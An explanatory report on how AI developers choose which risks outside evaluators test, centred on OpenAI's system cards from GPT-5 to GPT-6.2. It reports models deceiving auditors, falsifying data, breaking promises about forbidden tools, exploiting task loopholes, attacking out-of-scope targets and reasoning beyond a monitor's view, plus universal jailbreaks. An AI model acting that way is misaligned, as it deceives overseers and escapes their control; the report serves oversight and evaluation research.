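# How AI developers choose which risks outside evaluators test

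## How outside testing of AI models is arranged

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their major models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Their own staff do most of this work, but they invite outside nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes to do some of it. The developer usually decides which risk each outside group examines, so a group that tested only for biological risks can't tell the public whether the model could help with cyberattacks.

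An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence about it. A risk domain is a kind of harm that developers treat as one subject of testing, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or manipulation.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The developer writes it, including the passages on what outsiders found. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's collection of companies' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

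The system card is based on a safety framework, a policy in which the developer names the severe risks it tracks and commits to certain steps when a model reaches set levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI commits to having strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

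These policies change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

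### The evaluators

Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are AI developers. Six names come up most often:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models work on their own, above all at AI research, using tasks it has built for the purpose.
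- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing while it pursues an aim its developers did not intend.
- SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology, and whether the safeguards against that work.
- Irregular, a security company that traded as Pattern Labs until 2025, tests hacking ability.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with a wider remit. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from 2024, its staff listed chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomy, safeguards, and effects on individuals and society.
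- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, concentrates on national-security risks and on standards for testing. OpenAI mentions a testing partnership with it in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

When evaluators specialize like these, a developer will naturally give each one the subject it knows, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. This makes the choice of evaluator hard to separate from the choice of domain. For example, a developer that works only with METR and Apollo Research has in effect decided that no outsider will test for biological risks.

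### From a list of risks to a choice of evaluator

The developer first chooses which risk domains to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, "net new" (not achievable with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

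Measurability is an important criterion for choosing which risks to test. Some capabilities could contribute to severe harm but fail one of the criteria for OpenAI's tracked categories, so OpenAI puts them in a separate group called "research categories". These include sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test so that the result is misleading, and undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving its overseers. OpenAI's commitment on third-party capability testing covers only the tracked categories. The company may still hire someone to look for deception, but this commitment does not require it to. The lists also differ between companies. Cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories but has no threshold of its own in Anthropic's policy.

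The developer next decides whether to send a domain to an outside evaluator at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three developers' frameworks. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind includes "external evaluations" in its risk assessments, also "as appropriate". OpenAI sets more conditions. It must first "deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and it will then work with third parties "when available and feasible". Its commitment on outside tests of safeguards has similar conditions and also requires that high-quality testing be available.

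These passages let the developer judge what is appropriate and feasible. They do not name any domain that outsiders must examine or require the developer to explain why it left one out. Laws in the European Union and Illinois have begun to limit this discretion.

Anthropic has one firmer rule, which applies to the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. In these reports, which are broader than system cards, Anthropic argues for its view of the overall danger from its models. An outside organisation must review any report that covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated research and whose public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic set up, can also demand a review. Anthropic promises that at least one reviewer will see every section, so in principle the review covers every domain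 in the report. The reviewers assess Anthropic's evidence and reasoning but are not required to run any tests.

The UK institute is a partial exception because its staff choose their own priorities, though they still need the developer to give them access. They say they favour the risks that could do the most harm, those where government has special expertise, and those that nobody else is covering. They count freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of an outside evaluator.

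The developer also picks the organisation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise, including knowledge of how tests can mislead, and for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. For reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic also excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. This condition is sensible but awkward, because those companies are the natural customers for specialists in testing advanced AI. One developer, responding to the Future of Life Institute, preferred not to say which organisations it had used.

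### The claim under test

Once the developer has a domain and an evaluator, it must decide what the evaluator should find out. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An outsider may rerun the developer's tests, which the Forum calls replication. It may instead carry out a methodology review, which judges, without running anything, whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a quiz about pathogens tests the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A holistic review also examines the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. Replication can catch mistakes that staff made while running a test, which a methodology review cannot. But it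 takes time and computing power, and it may require prompts, scoring rules or infrastructure that the developer wants to keep secret.

When the aim is robustness, the outside evaluator examines a safety claim differently from the developer, using "methods developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". Examples include METR's task suites, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and adversarial testing, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards with the techniques an attacker would use.

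Supplementation is closer to hiring help. A developer without its own biosecurity specialists might bring one in to design a test for internal use, or add outside staff during a busy period. The Forum says such work is less about evaluating safety claims. Although the specialist is an outsider, the work hardly counts as an independent check of the developer's conclusions.

Even the robustness function gives evaluators less freedom than it may seem to, because they choose their methods but not the domain. OpenAI describes outside teams applying their own methods to a particular frontier capability. This protects against errors within that domain, but not against a bad choice of domains. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably hardened target, a capability close to OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. An outside team can build its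 own target network, give the model better tools than the developer did and let it run for longer, and it may well overturn the claim. But if the same model is unusually good at persuading people to hand over their savings, the team will not discover this, because nobody asked it to test for that.

The Forum names four factors that should guide how a developer mixes the three functions: how close the model is to a capability threshold, how the developer will deploy it, what expertise the developer already has, and which specific risks cause concern. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing.

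This is a reasonable way to allocate scarce experts, but it depends mainly on the developer's own tests to show how far a model is from a threshold. If those tests understate what the model can do, the developer will conclude that the model is far from the threshold and order the lightest outside check when a heavier one would have been most useful. OpenAI's procedure has a similar risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results of automated tests and then decides whether to recommend a "deep dive", which may include third-party evaluation. OpenAI itself treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, which is a good reason not to rule out outside testing because of a low result.

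### Model version, time and publication

The version of the model an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. In a capability test, the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do, and refusals of dangerous requests would obscure some of that. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for a "helpful only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse, as well as the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. A safeguard test examines the protections themselves, so the evaluator needs them in place, as close as possible to the form customers will get.

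Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, through an API, the interface that other software uses to send a model requests. Some evaluators have received variants that do not refuse requests. The final model often arrives late, so the UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, though it acknowledges that nobody has worked out how similar a proxy must be for its results to apply to the final model.

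The same institute gives a rough idea of how long decent work takes. Its staff sort their tests into three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | Time needed for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days |
| Standard | Manual efforts to draw out capabilities, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes trials of how much a model helps human users | Several weeks |

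They say the light tier has low accuracy and gives low confidence that the tests have found the model's best performance. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators sometimes have only days instead of weeks to test a model before release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, which limits how much each of them can use it. An evaluator in that position can do something like the institute's light tier but not much more, however skilled its staff. Preparation helps a little. The UK institute, for example, designs its tests and drafts the format of its report before the model arrives.

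The last step is publication. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company: no information at all, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. These options fit other kinds of testing just as well. Anthropic asks reviewers of its risk reports to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving them. It forbids them to reveal confidential information but otherwise leaves them free to publish, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these include time to fix findings before publication. The argument for such a delay is good when the finding is a working way around a safeguard, but much weaker when the finding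 merely embarrasses the company.

### Four reasons for a gap

There are four possible reasons why no outside evaluator has examined a domain, and some reflect worse on the developer than others.

The developer may not have asked outside evaluators to test a risk. The frameworks allow this, and it is hard to see from outside because system cards rarely list the tests a company chose not to commission. The available evidence can be indirect. For example, the contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) show a separate heading for independent external testing in the chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cybersecurity and on harmful manipulation, but not in the parts of the loss-of-control chapter on capability thresholds and automated AI research. This suggests a gap in outside testing but doesn't establish one, since an outside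 team could have contributed under another heading.

Sometimes no evaluator has the skills to test a particular risk. The Frontier Model Forum reports a scarcity of experts who combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at getting a model to show everything it can do. A good virologist may be a poor tester of language models, and it is more common for a good tester to know little virology. The few people who are good at both can only work on a limited number of models at once.

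Secrecy is another obstacle. Commercial secrecy covers details such as how much computing power a company uses and how it trains its models. Anthropic gives this as a reason it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see privately what the public cannot. State secrecy is harder to overcome. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological risk among its research categories partly because nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". A private evaluator without clearance is no better placed to study this than OpenAI, but a government institute may be much better placed. The Forum therefore thinks outside testing may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where the developer may lack the data.

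Finally, a risk may have no accepted test. The Forum notes that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities do not yet exist, so assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results. For some of OpenAI's research categories, researchers have not yet worked out in enough detail how the harm would come about, so they do not know what to measure. A methodology review can partly fill this gap. OpenAI hopes to extend its use to cases where outsiders cannot practically run the tests themselves or where external evaluations may not yet exist.

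A phrase like "when available and feasible" covers all of the last three reasons, and a developer that simply preferred not to ask could also use it as an excuse. Comparing companies can sometimes show which reason applies. If one developer has found an outsider to test a domain, its rivals will struggle to argue that no evaluator has the skill or that no usable test exists. Google's heading on external testing for manipulation is evidence that outsiders can test that domain, so after October 2026, a large developer with no outside testing of manipulation needs some other explanation.

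## OpenAI's division of domains among testers, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's releases since August 2025 are the best-documented case of a developer dividing risk domains among outside testers. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names nine organisations that tested the model, most of them on one or two subjects. OpenAI has since explained its approach in two posts, and its later system cards show which domains still had an outside tester.

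### Who tested GPT-5

Nine outside groups tested the GPT-5 family of models. They concentrated on gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and usually compared it with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Six of the groups were METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), the UK AI Security Institute and the US institute CAISI. Two more were FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, and Gray Swan, a company that runs open contests to break models' safeguards. The ninth, Microsoft's AI Red Team, is an outsider only in a loose sense, because Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

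Several testers looked for jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read.

| Tester | Domain | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, above all in AI research | Three weeks, some of the model's written reasoning, background facts from OpenAI | Unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster |
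| Apollo Research | Deception and sandbagging | Normal and helpful-only versions, limited view of the reasoning | Deceptive action in about 4% of runs (o3: 8%) |
| SecureBio | Biology | Normal and helpful-only versions | 41% on a virology test where human experts scored 23%; similar to o3 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyberattack | 50 turns per challenge | Solved 17 of 18 easy, 8 of 14 medium and 0 of 4 hard challenges |
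| FAR.AI | Safeguards on biology | 80 hours over one week | No jailbreak that beat every layer and kept good output |
| Gray Swan | Safeguards on biology, prompt injection | Contest platform | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, safeguards | Early access, prototype safeguards and their unpublished design | One jailbreak that beat every layer |
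| CAISI | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, safeguards | Early access | None in the system card |
| Microsoft | 18 areas of harm | Several weeks, several versions | As safe as o3 or safer in most areas |

METR had the widest brief of the specialists. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI reports METR's estimate for GPT-5 as 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval: 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR considered GPT-5's time horizon far too short for the model to speed up AI research tenfold. It also thought GPT-5 unlikely to sabotage AI development or to manage "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control.

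These conclusions relied partly on what OpenAI told METR. For example, OpenAI said that it had not directly pressured the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR said this kind of information gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. It also noted that a model that can speed up or sabotage AI research is already dangerous when only the company's own staff are using it, so if METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have been before it received access.

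Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations designed to provoke deception in GPT-5. The helpful-only version acted deceptively in 28% of runs, seven times the rate of the normal version. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports, for example, that GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. OpenAI reported this work under sandbagging, one of its research categories, so the evaluation went beyond OpenAI's commitment on third-party testing.

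SecureBio's work overlapped with OpenAI's. OpenAI runs its own virology test using questions from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, so agreement between OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology results is closer to replication than to independent evidence. SecureBio added tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and manually probed hazardous topics. It also matched each part of its evaluation to a step in OpenAI's internal analysis of how an attacker would proceed.

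Pattern Labs concluded that gpt-5-thinking would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking, and with hints it became the first OpenAI model to break into a mock online retailer. Pattern Labs may therefore have tested the right domain but not the most capable model in the family. OpenAI judged that even the smaller model fell short of its High threshold.

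The tests of biological safeguards show how much testers' access can matter. FAR.AI, working through the API, found partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring system, though using it badly degraded the model's answers. The UK institute could read OpenAI's content policy, the design of its monitors and the monitors' reasoning, and it found a jailbreak that got past all the safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing the vulnerability and that, in practice, anyone developing such a jailbreak would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. Access may not fully explain the difference in results, because the two teams may also have differed in skill and time.

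Microsoft's list of 18 areas is the broadest. It includes persuasion, which OpenAI's framework no longer tracked, and psychosocial harms such as emotional dependency. More than 70 Microsoft experts took part, and automated tools ran almost a million hostile conversations. Microsoft's list is also the hardest to use, because OpenAI gives no score for any area. It reports only general judgements, such as that GPT-5 could respond better to some users in distress, and doesn't say what the testers found about persuasion.

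OpenAI also hired individual testers. It reports more than 400 external testers and over 5,000 hours of work across all its campaigns. Each campaign addressed a specific hypothesis about the model's safety. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to get the models to help plan violent attacks. They judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 65% of blind comparisons. These testers could explore the subject freely, but OpenAI had designed the campaign.

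Each of the framework's three tracked categories had at least one outside tester for GPT-5, so coverage, meaning the share of a stated list of domains that an external evaluator examined, was complete by OpenAI's own list. Coverage of chemistry is still weak, because chemistry shares a category with biology, OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for both, and the system card contains no outside tester's figure for chemical weapons.

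### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides this work into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and expert probing. It describes independent evaluations as open-ended testing by outside teams with their own methods, aimed at a claim about "a particular frontier capability". Its examples are biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming. Three of the four correspond to tracked categories in OpenAI's framework, so outside teams largely test the same risks that the framework tracks.

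OpenAI gives these teams early versions of the model and, where a test needs them, versions with fewer safeguards. It also shows them selected results from its own evaluations so they can see where the model has improved. This must save a good deal of time, but it may also lead outsiders towards improvements OpenAI has already noticed, and one reason to hire them is to find improvements it has missed.

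Expert probing is less formal. For GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, an earlier product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through biological scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model, then score how much it would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The specialists could invent realistic workflows that a fixed set of questions would miss. But the novice score is an expert's guess, and a virologist may not notice which step would have stopped a novice. Only a trial with actual novices would directly measure how much the model helps them.

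OpenAI's main example of a methodology review is gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a malicious user could remove its safeguards and teach it more biology or hacking. OpenAI tried this first, training the model towards harmful abilities and checking whether the result reached its High threshold in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

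Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing this evidence. OpenAI showed them records of the test runs and details of the training, and they recommended changes. The company adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. OpenAI says the advice changed the final training process.

### OpenAI's reasons for reviewing gpt-oss

OpenAI said it chose a review because the experiments used a lot of resources and needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. It argued that independent tests would therefore probably have revealed little about the worst case, and that assessors could do more good by checking its claim.

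The argument works well if a small team had tried and failed to make gpt-oss dangerous, since OpenAI could fairly have replied that a richer attacker might succeed. But a success would have been very informative, because it would have shown that the attack didn't require a large laboratory. An outside attempt on a small budget can therefore disprove a claim of safety, even though it cannot confirm one.

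OpenAI could also have eased the shortage of infrastructure by letting outsiders design the harmful training and run it on OpenAI's own machines, though this would have taken some computing power and staff time. Expertise is harder to provide, but at least one outside body wanted to do this kind of work. The UK AI Security Institute had already asked developers in 2024 to let it train models further during its tests.

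Timing is a better argument for the review, although OpenAI does not put it this way. Once the weights were public, any group could try to train the model for harm, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw it. Outside scrutiny could affect the release decision only if it came beforehand, and several weeks may have been long enough for a review but too short for a second set of large experiments. A thorough assessment would have combined the review with a modest independent attempt to train the model for harm.

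Methodology review is also limited in scope. The assessors could criticise how OpenAI had tested biology and hacking, but they started from OpenAI's question about those areas.

### Contract terms that affect scope

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in the same post. None of them defines a domain, but one clause can still limit what a firm tests. It bars testers from using confidential information, which includes unreleased models and their outputs, "other than to perform Services for OpenAI". If a firm under contract to test hacking noticed that an early model was suspiciously persuasive, it would need OpenAI's agreement to investigate using that model, unless its contract described the services broadly.

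Testers may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", and a helpful-only version normally stays private, so findings from it still need approval after the ordinary model is released. Those findings are often the most useful ones about capability. In one of the excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

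METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's GPT-5 report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR thus received better evidence than usual but gave up some control over what it could say.

### Narrower scope inside a domain

A developer can also choose the individual queries that testers use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the UK institute tested that model's cyber safeguards. In six hours of expert work, the institute's staff developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. It produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model used tools.

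Many security requests are harmless from a defender and dangerous from an attacker, so testers need to know which ones OpenAI means to block. With a fixed list of those requests, they can also repeat the test after a repair. But testing from a list drawn from OpenAI's policy can't reveal a harmful request that the policy overlooks.

The restriction did little to weaken this finding, because one working jailbreak is enough to prove that the safeguards can fail. It would have mattered much more if the institute had found no jailbreak, because that result would have applied only to the queries OpenAI chose and to six hours of effort. A careless summary would easily have turned it into a general claim about cyber misuse.

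OpenAI changed the safeguards several times after the test. The institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external campaigns, which also used prompts and scoring rules meant to probe its policy boundary. Experts developed some of the biology scoring rules, but these too corresponded to OpenAI's own list of biological risks.

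### Stating the claim under test

OpenAI's advice to evaluators became more specific in May 2026. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company recommends that every report state which kind of claim the test can support:

- A capability claim is about what a model can do, so the evaluator should use the strongest realistic set-up and explain why it is a fair proxy.
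- A safeguard claim needs an attacker with stated skills and resources, and an attack as strong as that person could plausibly mount.
- A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, even if a special set-up would bring out more from one of them.

Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. A poor harness or a small budget can hide an ability. When the UK institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the upper limit. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a score as a result for the harness and budget used. By this standard, Pattern Labs showed only that GPT-5 solved no hard challenges within 50 turns, not that it was unable to solve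 them.

The playbook also asks evaluators to look for false successes. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes earned credit by exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

These are good rules, and they would have made several results in the GPT-5 card easier to interpret. Their main omission is how the subject of a test was chosen. OpenAI wants a report to describe the claim, tasks, model, budget and checks for error, but does not ask for it to say who selected the domain, who wrote the queries, or what the evaluator wanted to test but could not. An evaluator's report on GPT-5.5's safeguards could follow the whole playbook without mentioning that the developer had supplied the questions.

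In the post, OpenAI also leaves for later the question of how outsiders should test misalignment or a model's dispositions, although Apollo Research had been doing such work for OpenAI since before GPT-5. The company now asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. The baseline should catch weak set-ups, and evaluators can still add their own methods, but OpenAI has begun to influence how they test as well as which domains they cover.

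### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

The next table compares the outside testers OpenAI lists for the capabilities and behaviour of three models. It leaves out safeguard tests and Microsoft's broad review. For the newest model, it draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Domain | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | SecureBio, UK institute, CAISI | SecureBio, CAISI | SecureBio |
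| Cyberattack | Pattern Labs, UK institute, CAISI | Irregular, UK institute, CAISI | Irregular |
| AI self-improvement | METR | None | None |
| Deception and sabotage | Apollo Research, METR | Apollo Research | Apollo Research, UK institute |
| Monitorability | None | None | UK institute |
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan and others | None | Gray Swan |

SecureBio, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and Apollo Research each tested the same domain throughout. SecureBio found that one early version of GPT-5.5 matched or beat nearly every other model on tests of biological knowledge, and it called the model's potential to help expert planners "a critical biosecurity consideration". Hacking ability grew quickly: GPT-5 solved none of Irregular's hard challenges, whereas GPT-5.5 solved every challenge in the basic suite and 7 of 11 in a newer suite of long attacks. Apollo Research found low rates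 of covert action in GPT-5.5, except on one coding test.

OpenAI reported no capability results from either government institute for GPT-5, but in April 2026 it summarised results from both for GPT-5.5. CAISI found no broad increase over GPT-5's helpful-only version in biological capabilities relevant to national security. The UK institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

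The added outside testing of Astra covered its behaviour. The UK institute built a new evaluation after real cases of models attacking open-source software projects. It gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute also studied monitorability, or how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a monitor to check.

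The list of domains grew, but lack of time limited some of the tests. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, about as long as the UK institute allows for its lightest tier of testing, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the time was so short. The UK institute ran out of time for the monitorability tests in which Astra would have acted as an agent.

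OpenAI's own testing is sometimes stricter than an outside evaluator's. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. That result alone could have suggested that Astra was just below OpenAI's Critical threshold. When OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and many hours to work, it broke into the official release of a widely used browser and gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated the model Critical.

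### The missing test of self-improvement

The clearest loss of outside testing since GPT-5 is in AI self-improvement. OpenAI lists only its own tests in the self-improvement chapter of the GPT-5.5 card, and it does the same for Astra. The gap dates back at least to GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which OpenAI lists an external evaluation under cybersecurity but none under self-improvement. By the measure that gave GPT-5 full coverage, GPT-5.5 and Astra had outside capability tests in two of the three tracked categories.

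METR's earlier work on GPT-5 cannot fill the gap, because progress by GPT-5.4 had probably exceeded the margin METR allowed for. METR said its conclusions should hold for improvements up to about the size of the one from o3 to GPT-5, when the time horizon grew by a factor of 1.5. Its corrected time horizon for GPT-5.4 is more than 2.5 times the one for GPT-5, though changes to METR's task suite make this comparison rough.

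A lack of evaluators or tests is an unlikely explanation, since METR had both and used them on GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes that evaluation in the May playbook but does not say whether METR did it before release. OpenAI gives no reason in the cards. It may not have asked METR, or METR may have been busy or preferred another kind of assessment, given its complaint that pre-release tests come too late for this risk.

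Secrecy is a more plausible obstacle. Several of OpenAI's tests use its private code, bugs from its own research or its own hardware, and few outsiders could repeat them. But in November 2025 the company recommended methodology review for such cases, where access or infrastructure makes direct testing impractical. The self-improvement chapters for GPT-5.5 and Astra record no such review. An outside reader might at least have caught an error in the GPT-5.5 chapter, where OpenAI names GPT-5.4 Thinking instead of GPT-5.5 in concluding that the model falls short of the High threshold.

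A test may have taken place even where the table has an empty cell. The cyber chapter for Astra has no entry for the UK institute, yet in December 2026 the institute reported that both Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network. CAISI could also have tested Astra without an entry in the capability chapters. For GPT-6.2, the institute's report shows that an outsider tested hacking ability, but not who, if anyone, tested biology or self-improvement.

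## Who tested what in the system cards of 2023 to 2025

The lack of an outside test of self-improvement for GPT-5.5 is easy to notice because GPT-5 had one. Most gaps are harder to notice because the developer never had an outside tester for the domain, so they show up only in a comparison between companies. The table below covers ten releases by five developers, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

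### How the table counts outside tests

The table separates organisations from individuals. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that the company has used external red-teamers, outsiders who try to make a model misbehave, since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Many of them are individual specialists who give their results to OpenAI's staff and publish nothing. "Experts" in the table means that only individual specialists of this kind examined the domain.

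Each test appears under the risk the tester set out to measure. For example, METR's tasks for GPT-4o included some cybersecurity work, but METR wanted to know how well the model could act on its own, so the test appears under autonomy. Tests of safeguards are not included.

Helping to write a test that the developer then runs doesn't count either. Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents, helped OpenAI design questions for GPT-4o, but OpenAI ran the study. Anthropic had similar help with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute lists SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science as co-developers of Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Irregular as co-developer of 23 private hacking challenges. The Frontier Model Forum would call this supplementation. Counting it would fill several empty cells in the table without adding an independent check.

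"Unnamed" means the developer reported outside testing without naming the tester. "Unclear" means a named organisation tested the model but the developer did not say for which risks. "Own report" means the evaluator also published an account of its work.

"None reported" does not prove that no outside test took place. For most models it means that the developer's card mentions no outside tester for the domain. For o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it means that the Future of Life Institute's records contain none. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, draws on 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had issued since March 2023. Anyone who reads only system cards will probably miss some of that work.

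| Model | Biology and chemistry | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattack | Autonomy and AI research | Deception and other dispositions | Manipulation | Societal harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Experts | Experts | Experts | ARC (own report) | None reported | Experts | Experts |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | None reported | None reported | None reported | METR (own report) | Apollo Research | Experts | Experts |
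| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | METR | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | US and UK institutes (own report) | None reported | US and UK institutes (own report) | US and UK institutes (own report); probably METR | None reported | None reported | Unnamed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed | Unnamed | None reported | None reported | Unnamed |
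| Llama 4 (April 2025) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| o3 (April 2025) | US and UK institutes | None reported | US and UK institutes, Pattern Labs | METR, UK institute | Apollo Research, METR | None reported | None reported |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | None reported | None reported | Unnamed | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
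| GPT-5 (August 2025) | SecureBio, US and UK institutes | None reported | Pattern Labs, US and UK institutes | METR (own report) | Apollo Research (own report), METR | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | UK institute, Apollo Research | None reported | None reported |

### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 in all. It chose what they would test based partly on risks seen in earlier language models and partly on areas of growing interest to users. It also acknowledged that this method was biased, probably towards risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

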